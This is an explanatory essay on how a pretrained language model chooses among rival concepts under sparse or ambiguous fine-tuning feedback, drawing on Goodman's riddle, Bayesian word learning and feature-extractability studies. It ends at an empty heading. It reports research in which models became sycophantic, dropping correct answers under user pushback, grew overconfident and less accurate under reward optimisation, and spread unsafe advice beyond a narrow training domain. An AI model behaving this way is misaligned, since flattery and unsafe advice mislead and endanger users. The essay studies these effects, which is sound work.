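# Which Concept a Pretrained Model Learns from Limited Feedback

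## Feedback that fits more than one concept

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it in two phases. In the first, it learns many distinctions from a very large body of text, such as true and false, polite and rude, cheap and expensive, or French and Spanish. In the second, the developers train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. These examples usually fit several of the distinctions the model has already learned. If every answer that people liked was both true and pleasant to hear, then "give true answers" and "give pleasant answers" explain their choices equally well, and the two rules conflict only when the true answer is unpleasant. How the model answers in that case depends partly on the examples and partly on what it learned in the first phase.

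### How the training works

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used another 100 billion tokens from documents the developers chose to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding.

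The model receives feedback after pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training the model on pairs of prompts and responses, still by predicting the next token, so that it learns to follow instructions.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. A person, or another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers can then fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r$, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference in score:

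$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on the pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can come from a reward model or a fixed rule, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct.

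### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many properties correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Researchers check for this by training a linear classifier on the activations. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) did so in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, using image models and pictures of land birds and water birds that had been cut out and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A linear classifier could separate the combinations of bird and background far better in pretrained networks than in networks without pretraining.

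A linear classifier finds only the property that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation. These auxiliary networks learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate a given direction and try to name it.

Fine-tuning could in principle change every weight. In practice many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) calls the standard approach for large models. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction, in the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026):

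$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ (unrelated to the reward) is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the two factors hold 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) states the hypothesis behind the method, which is that the changes fine-tuning needs to make have low intrinsic rank. This is compatible with fine-tuning mostly strengthening or weakening existing directions, but doesn't prove it, since a low-rank change can also add new ones.

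### Rival concepts

From here on, a concept is a distinction the model can already represent and act on, such as "true", "sounds true", "cheap" or "American". When the feedback is comparisons, we can treat a concept as a rule that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the answer with more of the property.

Rival concepts are two or more concepts that fit the training examples equally well but disagree on other inputs. "Has more words" and "has more letters" fit the same examples, but they disagree so rarely that it hardly matters which one the model uses. "Accurate" and "brief" disagree often, but they aren't rivals if the labellers kept choosing long, accurate answers, because those examples rule out "brief".

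Training data are underspecified when they do not settle which of several rival concepts is meant. A disambiguating example is an input for which the rival concepts require different answers. Its label is evidence against one of them when used in training, and the model's response to it in testing shows which one the model learned. Tamkin and colleagues, who use the term, give the simple example of a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles, which could sort by colour or by shape. The label of a blue square would show which was intended.

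D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data (examples set aside from the same source as the training data). Testing on held-out data, the usual quality check, therefore can't detect the problem. For example, held-out red squares and blue circles can't show whether a model learned color or shape, just as the ones in the training set can't.

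### Two hundred comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 200 comparisons, and in every one the preferred answer is more accurate, longer, and more agreeable than the other, where "more agreeable" means it sides more with whatever the user said. Each of these three properties predicts all 200 choices. Each row below gives an input on which two of the properties predict different choices and the answers are roughly tied on the third.

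| Rivals | The user's message | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" picks A, "longer" picks B | What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra." | Three paragraphs on Sydney, ending with the claim that it is the capital |
| "Accurate" picks A, "agreeable" picks B | I'm certain the capital of Australia is Sydney. | "No, the capital is Canberra." | "Yes, the capital is Sydney." |
| "Longer" picks A, "agreeable" picks B | I'd rather visit Sydney than Canberra. Good plan? | Four correct paragraphs on why Canberra makes the better trip | "Good plan. Sydney has beaches." |

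Combinations of these three concepts also fit the feedback. Suppose the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of accuracy, length and agreeableness. The preferred answer leads on all three in every pair, so any weights will reproduce the 200 choices, provided none is negative and at least one is above zero. The intended concept, accuracy alone, is one case in this continuous range of combinations.

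Ruling out one rival concept also does not ensure that the model learns the intended one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers got shorter, as planned, but they also became more confident in tone, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Penalizing length had led training to increase confidence instead, which the reward model also scored highly.

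### Few examples, or narrow ones

People call feedback "sparse" when there is little of it or when it covers only a narrow part of the situations the model will face, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. Fifty comparisons drawn from many kinds of situations may well include one where the accurate answer is the short one, while ten thousand from a single kind may include none.

Suppose the developer with 200 comparisons gathers 10,000, and the preferred answer is still more accurate, longer and more agreeable every time. Suppose also that labellers make some mistakes, so that one following either "accurate" or "longer" would choose the matching answer 95% of the time. Under either concept, the observed labels have probability $0.95^n$ after $n$ comparisons, so the ratio between the two probabilities is 1 whether $n$ is 200 or 10,000. The extra labels are strong evidence that the labellers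 weren't choosing at random, which would give the labels probability $0.5^n$, but they are no evidence about which of the two concepts the labellers followed.

More feedback helps separate accuracy from length only by adding pairs in which a short accurate answer beats a long inaccurate one. If one pair in a hundred were like this, 200 pairs would contain about two and 10,000 about a hundred. A developer who looked for such pairs could have included them in the first 200.

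According to Lamparth and colleagues, preference data leave the reward underdetermined "independent of sample size". Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, if every score is raised by an amount that depends only on the prompt, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt stays the same, and so does the choice between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) locates the dangerous ambiguity outside the coverage of the data, where two reward functions that agree on every training pair can rank answers in opposite orders.

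The obvious remedy is to collect examples that distinguish between the concepts. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who likes tennis articles. The reader may follow the professional circuit or want a better serve, and a few liked articles might not reveal which, or whether the reader would also like tennis satire. In the paper's system, a language model asks the person questions and presents invented edge cases. In the experiments, the replies were often more informative than labels or prompts that people wrote unaided. The method works only when a person or model can think of the relevant edge case.

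### How much real data resemble the invented case

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far responses in three public preference datasets sided with the user. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. These datasets therefore contain thousands of counterexamples to "always agree". But in all three, the preferred responses leaned towards agreement where the user had made a valid factual claim, which is where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn a broader link between agreement and reward from such data, though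 they did not test this.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind the DPO stage of an Olmo 3 model. A search found only 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact, and the preferred answer never gives in to a false claim in any of them. Yet the model dropped a correct answer under user pushback 32% of the time after this stage, up from 12% before it. Most of the rise came from pairs in which one large model wrote all the preferred answers and one tiny model wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels on those pairs, the rate at which the trained model dropped correct answers fell to 0.6%.

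A natural reading is that the pairs fit both "write the better answer" and "write as the large model would rather than as the tiny one", and that the second concept came with a habit nobody had asked for. The training method also matters, since supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

Labels can also favour the unintended concept outright. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed ratings of 29,347 responses, collected in late 2023. They found that length, formatting and refusal language predicted people's scores at least as well as text measures of the qualities those people had said they cared about. If labellers sometimes pick the longer answer over the more accurate one, "longer" may fit the data better than "accurate", and then the two are not rivals in the sense above. D'Amour and colleagues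 distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted the diagnosis, so the best-scoring classifier had to use them.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1955, well before it came up in machine learning, and called it the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains it using the invented property "grue". For some future time $t$, a thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald that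 anyone examines after $t$.

The usual objection is that "grue" is an artificial word whose definition depends on a date. Goodman replied by adding "bleen", for things examined before $t$ and blue, or otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or otherwise bleen", so to that speaker "green" is the word that depends on a date. Appeals to simplicity have the same problem. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports Goodman's answer that what counts as simple depends on the language.

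So evidence alone never fixes which predicate to carry over to new cases, or "project," as Goodman put it. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has since borrowed the term for ethical training in language models. Goodman's answer was that when two hypotheses have the same track record, we should choose the one whose predicate is better entrenched. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have projected it many times before and "grue" hardly ever. This rule describes how people choose without showing that they are right to, but a description is enough for predicting what a trained model will do.

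Pretraining seems to give a model something similar. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies Goodman's problem to deep learning, repeats the suggestion that green things look alike to us because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. Language models are trained to predict the next token. Countless sentences depend on the concepts "green", "accurate" and "polite", while only a handful of philosophy papers use "grue", so a network that represents the common distinctions predicts text better. When feedback arrives, the model already represents "accurate" but would have to construct "accurate on weekdays, long at weekends". The analogy is loose because Goodman was counting past inductions, whereas a distinction such as star signs can be common in human writing without ever having supported a good induction.

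Entrenchment also doesn't help choose between the concepts that fit the 200 comparisons, since "accurate", "longer" and "agreeable" are all everyday predicates. Goodman held that when two conflicting hypotheses both have support and neither is better entrenched, neither is projectible. A cautious person could then decline to predict, but a model has to produce some answer, so some difference between the hypotheses, perhaps a slight one, will determine which one it follows.

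### Selecting, learning and failing to generalize

All this concerns selecting among concepts the model already has, rather than learning a new one. If the developer wanted answers whose word count is a multiple of seven, the model would probably have to construct that concept from the examples. It already has the concept "accurate", which only needs to be connected to what the model does. The bird experiment gives some evidence that having the concepts beforehand matters. In the training photographs, 95% of birds appeared on the matching background. Tamkin and colleagues let each network request labels for the images it was least sure about. Pretrained networks kept requesting labels for birds on the wrong background, and needed as little as a fifth of the labels that random picking required for the same accuracy. Without pretraining, requesting labels this way didn't help or made the networks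 worse, plausibly because uncertainty between "water bird" and "water" can guide a network's requests only if the network can represent both.

A model that learns the wrong concept can still generalize. We could test the model from the invented case on 100 new comparisons where the accurate answer is longer, as in training, and 100 where it is shorter. If the model had only memorized its training pairs, it would pick the accurate answer about 50 times in each set. If it had learned "accurate", it would pick the accurate answer close to 100 times in both. If it had learned "longer", it would score close to 100 on the first set and close to 0 on the second, because it would consistently pick the longer answer.

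D'Amour and colleagues found a related pattern in working systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The copies did equally well on ordinary held-out data. On tests built to probe particular weaknesses, some did worse than others, with some relying on one shortcut and some on another.

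## A Bayesian account of which concept wins

A concept can win because it fits the examples better, or because the model favoured it to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. For concepts $A$ and $B$ and training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, or how many times more probable $A$ is than $B$ given the data. The prior odds, $P(A)/P(B)$, here represent how strongly pretraining favours $A$ over $B$ before any feedback. The likelihood ratio, $P(D \mid A)/P(D \mid B)$, compares how probable the data are under each concept.

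In the invented case of the 200 comparisons, the likelihood ratio between "accurate" and "longer" was 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If pretraining favoured "longer" by three to one, the odds are still three to one in its favour after the feedback.

### Four Dalmatians

Psychologists worked out much of this account to explain how people learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the next three feps are also Dalmatians, all three meanings are still possible, but "Dalmatian" now seems the best guess.

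Their explanation is that four Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog" and the examples were a random sample of dogs. A concept $h$ that covers $\text{size}(h)$ objects gives each of them a probability of $1/\text{size}(h)$, so for $n$ examples $X$ that all fall under the concept,

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Suppose there are 20 dogs for every Dalmatian. One Dalmatian example then favours "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 20 to 1, and four favour it by $20^4$, or 160,000 to 1. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it quickly outweighs even a strong prior for "dog".

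The size principle is useful only with a prior that favors some sets of objects over others. A learner who gave every set the same prior would always prefer the set containing exactly the examples seen, and would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by allowing only a few sets, which they derived from people's ratings of how similar the objects were. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, count over 30,000 ways to group the 15 toys in one part of the experiment, of which the model considers 12.

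The formula assumes that someone drew the examples from the concept. If a stranger instead points at whatever walks past and the speaker says whether it is a fep, seeing four Dalmatians is evidence only that Dalmatians are common on that street. "Dalmatian" and "dog" both predict the answer "yes" each time, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many Dalmatians walk past.

### Why a narrow set of prompts earns a narrow concept nothing

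Fine-tuning is more like the example of the stranger in the street. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 6,000 medical questions with reckless answers. The model could learn "reckless about medicine" or "reckless about everything". A person reading the dataset might reason as in the Dalmatian example and ask why every question is medical if the developer wanted recklessness in general.

We can see where this reasoning enters by splitting the probability of the dataset into a part for the prompts $x_i$ and a part for the answers $y_i$:

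$$P(D \mid h) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid h)\, P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

The suspicious coincidence is entirely in $P(x_i \mid h)$, the probability of the prompts. But supervised fine-tuning usually minimizes a loss that covers only the answers:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This loss does not reward a concept for implying that the questions would all be medical. Both concepts predict a reckless answer to a medical question. If they predict it equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior determines which concept wins.

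The same is true of the other kinds of feedback. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a choice between two answers to a given prompt, and in reinforcement learning the reward depends on how the model responds to a prompt the developer supplied. Some developers include the prompts in the fine-tuning loss. That would teach the model to expect medical questions, but it could learn this without learning anything about how to answer other questions.

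Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, demonstrated the difference with an invented language of four verbs and three word orders. One verb never appeared in one of the word orders, even among the sentences marked incorrect. A Bayesian model of which sentences speakers produce treated this absence as evidence and classified the combination as ungrammatical. A logistic regression, trained only to label sentences as correct or incorrect, classified it as grammatical because most sentences with that verb and most with that word order had been correct.

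They also taught the language to 22 people. Some learned by listening to an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who never did, and they tended to reject the missing combination. The others guessed whether each sentence was correct and then received feedback, and they tended to accept the missing combination. Both groups saw the same sentences and were given the same information about which were correct. Fine-tuning resembles the logistic regression in that the missing cases count neither for nor against a concept, and the learner fills them in from whatever else it has.

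### How many examples it takes to beat a prior

Some invented numbers give a feel for the sizes involved. Say pretraining favours "reckless about everything" by 1,000 to 1. Say also that the narrow concept fits very slightly better and makes each training answer 0.1% more probable, perhaps because it picks up some turn of phrase peculiar to the medical answers. After $n$ examples the odds in favour of the broad concept are

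$$\frac{1000}{1.001^n}$$

These odds reach 1 when $n = \ln 1000 / \ln 1.001$, so the narrow concept becomes more probable after about 6,900 examples. With the developer's 6,000, the broad concept is still favored by about 2.5 to 1.

Suppose the developer adds three examples from other domains, such as sensible answers to questions about cooking, car repair and tax. "Reckless about medicine" predicts these answers better than "reckless about everything" does. If each answer is ten times likelier under the narrow concept, the three together multiply that concept's odds by 1,000, which cancels the broad concept's prior advantage. A fourth such example would put the narrow concept ahead by 10 to 1.

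| Each example is this much likelier under the narrow concept | Examples needed to cancel a prior of 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | No number is enough |
| 0.01% | About 69,000 |
| 0.1% | About 6,900 |
| 1% | About 690 |
| Twice as likely | About 10 |
| Ten times as likely | 3 |

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so odds of a million to one would just double every figure in the table. The number depends far more on what the examples contain.

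This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model, and it considers only two concepts. A third, "reckless except about cooking, car repair and tax", fits all the data as well as the narrow concept does and can be ignored only because its prior is low. Three cooking questions would be a worse choice than three questions from different domains, because "reckless except about cooking" is less contrived and so has a higher prior.

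### Learning what kind of concept to expect

A prior can come from experience. A child who has learned that balls are round and blocks are square may also notice that names for objects usually go with shape. When the child then learns the name of one unfamiliar object, they can immediately extend it to other things of that shape. Goodman called this kind of generalization about generalizations an overhypothesis. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, describes a study in which the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for shape-based categories over eight weeks. The children then preferred to group unfamiliar objects by shape.

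Charles Kemp and colleagues turned the idea into a Bayesian model in 2007. Each category $k$ has its own distribution $\theta_k$ over features such as shapes, and all of these come from one shared distribution:

$$\theta_k \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta)$$

$\beta$ describes which features are common overall, and $\alpha$ describes how mixed each category is. When $\alpha$ is small, one value dominates within each category, as when all balls are round. The learner infers $\alpha$ from the categories it already knows and uses it as part of its prior for the next category.

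In a language model, the corresponding expectation might be about people. If writers who are careless about medicine tend to be careless about money too, a network that predicts text well should learn this correlation, and it would favour the concept "reckless about everything" before fine-tuning began. The persona selection model applies Bayes' rule to kinds of speaker in this way.

Cacioli tested whether language models form overhypotheses. The models were tiny, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, and were trained on sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where the invented words after the noun name a shape, a colour and a texture. In the main version, each kind of object had a fixed shape, while colour and texture varied. Kemp's model gave an $\alpha$ of 0.005 on this text and 0.78 on a scrambled version, so the pattern was easy to find in principle. Across 120 training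 runs on this and seven other versions of the text, the language models always picked the right shape word over a wrong one for nouns from training, but were right about half the time for new nouns.

Cacioli takes this as evidence that predicting text doesn't produce overhypotheses, but the main test can't show that. The model had to choose which of two shapes goes with a noun it had never seen. Nothing about the noun indicates its shape, so a child who fully understood the rule would also score 50%.

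In a follow-up test, Cacioli gave the models one sentence about a new noun and then asked for its shape. The right word's average rank among the candidates improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models seem to have been repeating a recent shape word without tying it to the noun. They may have been unable to make that connection, because training had never adjusted the new nouns' vectors and the models processed all of these nouns almost identically. When Cacioli replaced these vectors with vectors from familiar nouns, the differences in processing returned. The experiment therefore leaves the question mostly open, especially for models hundreds or thousands of times larger.

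Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They gave pretrained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters lists of four words from one concept, such as birds or prime numbers, and measured how the first three words changed the model's internal representation of the fourth. They predicted this change by averaging the vectors for the four words and multiplying the average by a matrix. The same matrix worked for every concept, including concepts they had not used to fit it. A more flexible method that could treat each list differently did no better.

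The matrix strengthens some features and weakens others. In one model, it strengthens a direction that separates food from tools. Lepori and colleagues interpret the matrix as stored knowledge about which features the words in a list tend to share, which is very close to an overhypothesis. They studied how models use examples in a prompt while the weights stay fixed, so fine-tuning may work differently.

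### Do people follow the size principle?

The results from word learning are mixed. Jenkins and colleagues pointed out that in Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the narrowing should get stronger as children learn more categories, because a child who has no concept of a Labrador can't conclude that "fep" means Labrador. They repeated the experiment with 41 children and asked the parents which categories each child knew. The children who knew fewer categories extended a new word to things like other breeds of dog 26% of the time after one example, and never after three. The children who knew more showed no narrowing, the reverse of the prediction. Jenkins and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment.

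The order and timing of the examples also matter, although neither appears in the formula. Spencer, Perone and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect reversed when people saw the examples one at a time. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, investigated this in 12 experiments with 600 participants. They found a large effect whether the examples appeared together or in sequence, but it disappeared or reversed when the trials with three examples came before the trials with one. They suggested that people remembered the earlier examples, and so were not judging from the single example alone. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed existing data and concluded that timing does have a separate effect. Caplan also built a model that forms one guess at a meaning and revises it as examples arrive. The model narrows its guess as people do, but without comparing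 all the hypotheses, so narrowing alone is weak evidence that people are doing Bayesian inference.

People respond to where the examples come from, but unevenly. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they follow the size principle more often when told that the examples come from the category, though not consistently. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues, 2019), extra examples led people to interpret a category more narrowly when they were learning only that category, and more broadly when they were learning to tell two categories apart. People also use information that a count of examples leaves out. According to *The blowfish effect* (2019), children and adults infer a narrower meaning from an unusual member of a category than from a typical one.

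Most of this does little to weaken the argument that the size principle shouldn't apply to fine-tuning anyway. The widening that Hendrickson and colleagues found even fits that argument loosely, since telling two categories apart is closer to predicting labels for given inputs. The sensitivity to order is more worrying, because gradient descent has it too.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

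Gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which makes a batch of training answers more probable. The result depends on the order of the batches, the size of the steps and the number of passes through the data. None of these affects the result of Bayes' rule. The likelihoods have the same product in any order, and rereading an example adds no evidence. Gradient descent also keeps a single set of weights rather than a table of concepts and their probabilities, and the weights can settle on a blend of several concepts.

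This matters because trained models may not end up even roughly where Bayes' rule says they should. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that they do. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, varying the number of examples, the learning rate and other settings, then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on other subjects. After they transformed the percentages, the rate of unsafe advice in another domain rose roughly linearly with the rate in the training domain.

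The slope of that line depended on which layers they trained. From medicine to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. It was lower for the last layers in all ten pairs of domains. The pretrained models and the data were the same in both cases, so the pretrained model's prior and the likelihood together can't account for the difference. But when they trained models to flatter the user instead, the behaviour spread just as far whichever layers they updated.

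A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that training only the last layers changes the prior by making some concepts harder to reach. That seems fair, but the prior then describes the whole training procedure, and nobody could measure it by examining the pretrained model alone. It would also change over time. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that an earlier round of fine-tuning made the behaviour from a later round spread more widely, even when the two rounds taught different things.

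### What would make the account predictive

An adjustable prior can also explain any result after the fact. If a model fine-tuned on reckless medical advice becomes reckless everywhere, we can say the broad concept had the higher prior, and if it doesn't, we can say the narrow one did. Research on word learning has a version of this problem. Xu and Tenenbaum's model includes a bias towards everyday categories like "dog", and Jenkins and colleagues note that the strength of this bias is a free parameter, fitted to the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

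To make predictions with this account, researchers would have to list the rival concepts and estimate the prior before fine-tuning. One candidate measure of the prior is extractability, or how easily a classifier can read a feature out of the model's activations. Researchers would also need the likelihood ratio for each example, which they could estimate by training one copy of the model to follow the narrow concept and another to follow the broad one, then comparing the probabilities the two copies give to the same answer.

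Researchers can test the odds formula without knowing the prior in advance. If three examples with a likelihood ratio of ten are just enough to switch a model from the broad concept to the narrow one, about ten examples with a ratio of two should also be enough, since $2^{10}$ is close to $10^3$. If it took 200 of the weaker examples instead, no single prior could explain both results, and the Bayesian account would be at most a loose analogy.

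Mukherjee and colleagues come closest to a real forecast. They fitted their line on some of the models and used it to predict the spread in a model they had left out. The line explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as the spread from extreme sports to medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for an OLMo model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. The method also needs the fine-tuned model's rate in the training domain as an input, so it can forecast how far a behaviour will spread only once the model has learned it, whereas a measured prior would have to predict this before training starts.

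## Competition between features that fit equally well

Researchers can see which of two rival concepts a model favours by training it on examples that fit both and testing it on inputs where the two give different answers. They can then repeat the experiment with the same model and a different pair of concepts, or add training examples that fit only one of the concepts and count how many it takes to change the result. Papers on these experiments mostly call the concepts "features", meaning properties of an input such as its length or grammatical form.

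For example, every training sentence labeled 1 might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while every sentence labeled 0 has neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two. If the model answers 1 for sentences with an "-ing" main verb but no "the", and 0 for sentences with "the" but no such verb, it learned the grammatical feature.

### Grammar against surface cues

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 tasks of this kind by pairing each of four grammatical features, such as whether a sentence has an adjective or an irregular past verb, with each of five surface features, such as whether it is in title case, contains "the" or exceeds a certain length. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model could not succeed by recognising a template.

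They used RoBERTa, a network that learns by filling in hidden words in a text. They pretrained 12 copies from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature when no other feature competed with it. Most could, but models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. They excluded the failed runs from the analysis.

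When both features fit the training data perfectly, the 12 smaller-data models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with disambiguating examples that supported the grammatical feature.

| Words of pretraining text | Share of disambiguating examples at which grammar overtakes the surface feature |
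|---|---|
| 1 million | Never completely, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partway there with none |

These shares are small in absolute terms. When irregular past verbs competed with title case, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 disambiguating sentences in 10,000 to classify by the verbs, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed about 100.

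The result also depended on which surface feature competed with the grammatical one. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, even without disambiguating examples. Title case was the surface feature that competed most strongly with grammar. RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually ignored the word "the" even when its presence predicted every label.

### Measuring extractability and evidence

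BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, can be fine-tuned on pairs of sentences to judge whether the first implies the second. The fine-tuned model wrongly accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. It does so even though 10% of the training pairs with this kind of overlap had the opposite label, and a classifier can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. To explain why a model would rely on the weaker feature when a better one is available, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the outcome depends on how extractable each feature is and how much evidence the training data contain against the wrong one.

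They measured extractability with a probe, which is a classifier trained to detect one feature from the model's representations. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, since a probe may reach 99% on two features but need far more training for one of them. Description length captures this difference. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) explains description length with a sender and a receiver who both have the model's representations of some inputs. Only the sender knows the labels, and the aim is to transmit them in as few bits as possible.

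In the version that Lovering and colleagues used, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The $n_1$ yes-or-no labels in the first block cost one bit each. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the better it predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block costs:

$$\text{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{i+1} \mid x_{i+1})$$

MDL stands for minimum description length, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the labels $y_{i+1}$ of the next block after training on the first $i$ blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and the probe does no better than chance until some point, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. If it improves after 50 labels, the total description length is about 64 bits. If it improves after 500, the total is about 507 bits, although the final accuracy is the same.

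A low description length means high extractability. For an intended feature $t$ and a spurious (unintended) feature $s$, the relative extractability of $t$ is $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$. Evidence is the share of training examples that have $s$ but not $t$ and are labeled according to $t$.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough to eliminate the errors. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers match, which had a description length about a thousand times that of the spurious feature, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

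They then fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features and about 2,000 training sentences per pair. For each pair they found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model became nearly perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was more extractable relative to the competing one, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract, the models often used it even with no counterexamples in the training data.

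This is good evidence that extractability predicts which feature the model learns. But Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change while training the probe, so their measure is close to how quickly fine-tuning learns each feature on its own. That makes it less surprising that the measure predicts which feature fine-tuning learns when both are present. They also point out that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. To show that, someone would have to make a feature more extractable, for instance with an extra round of training, and see whether the model then needed fewer counterexamples.

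### Trading one for the other

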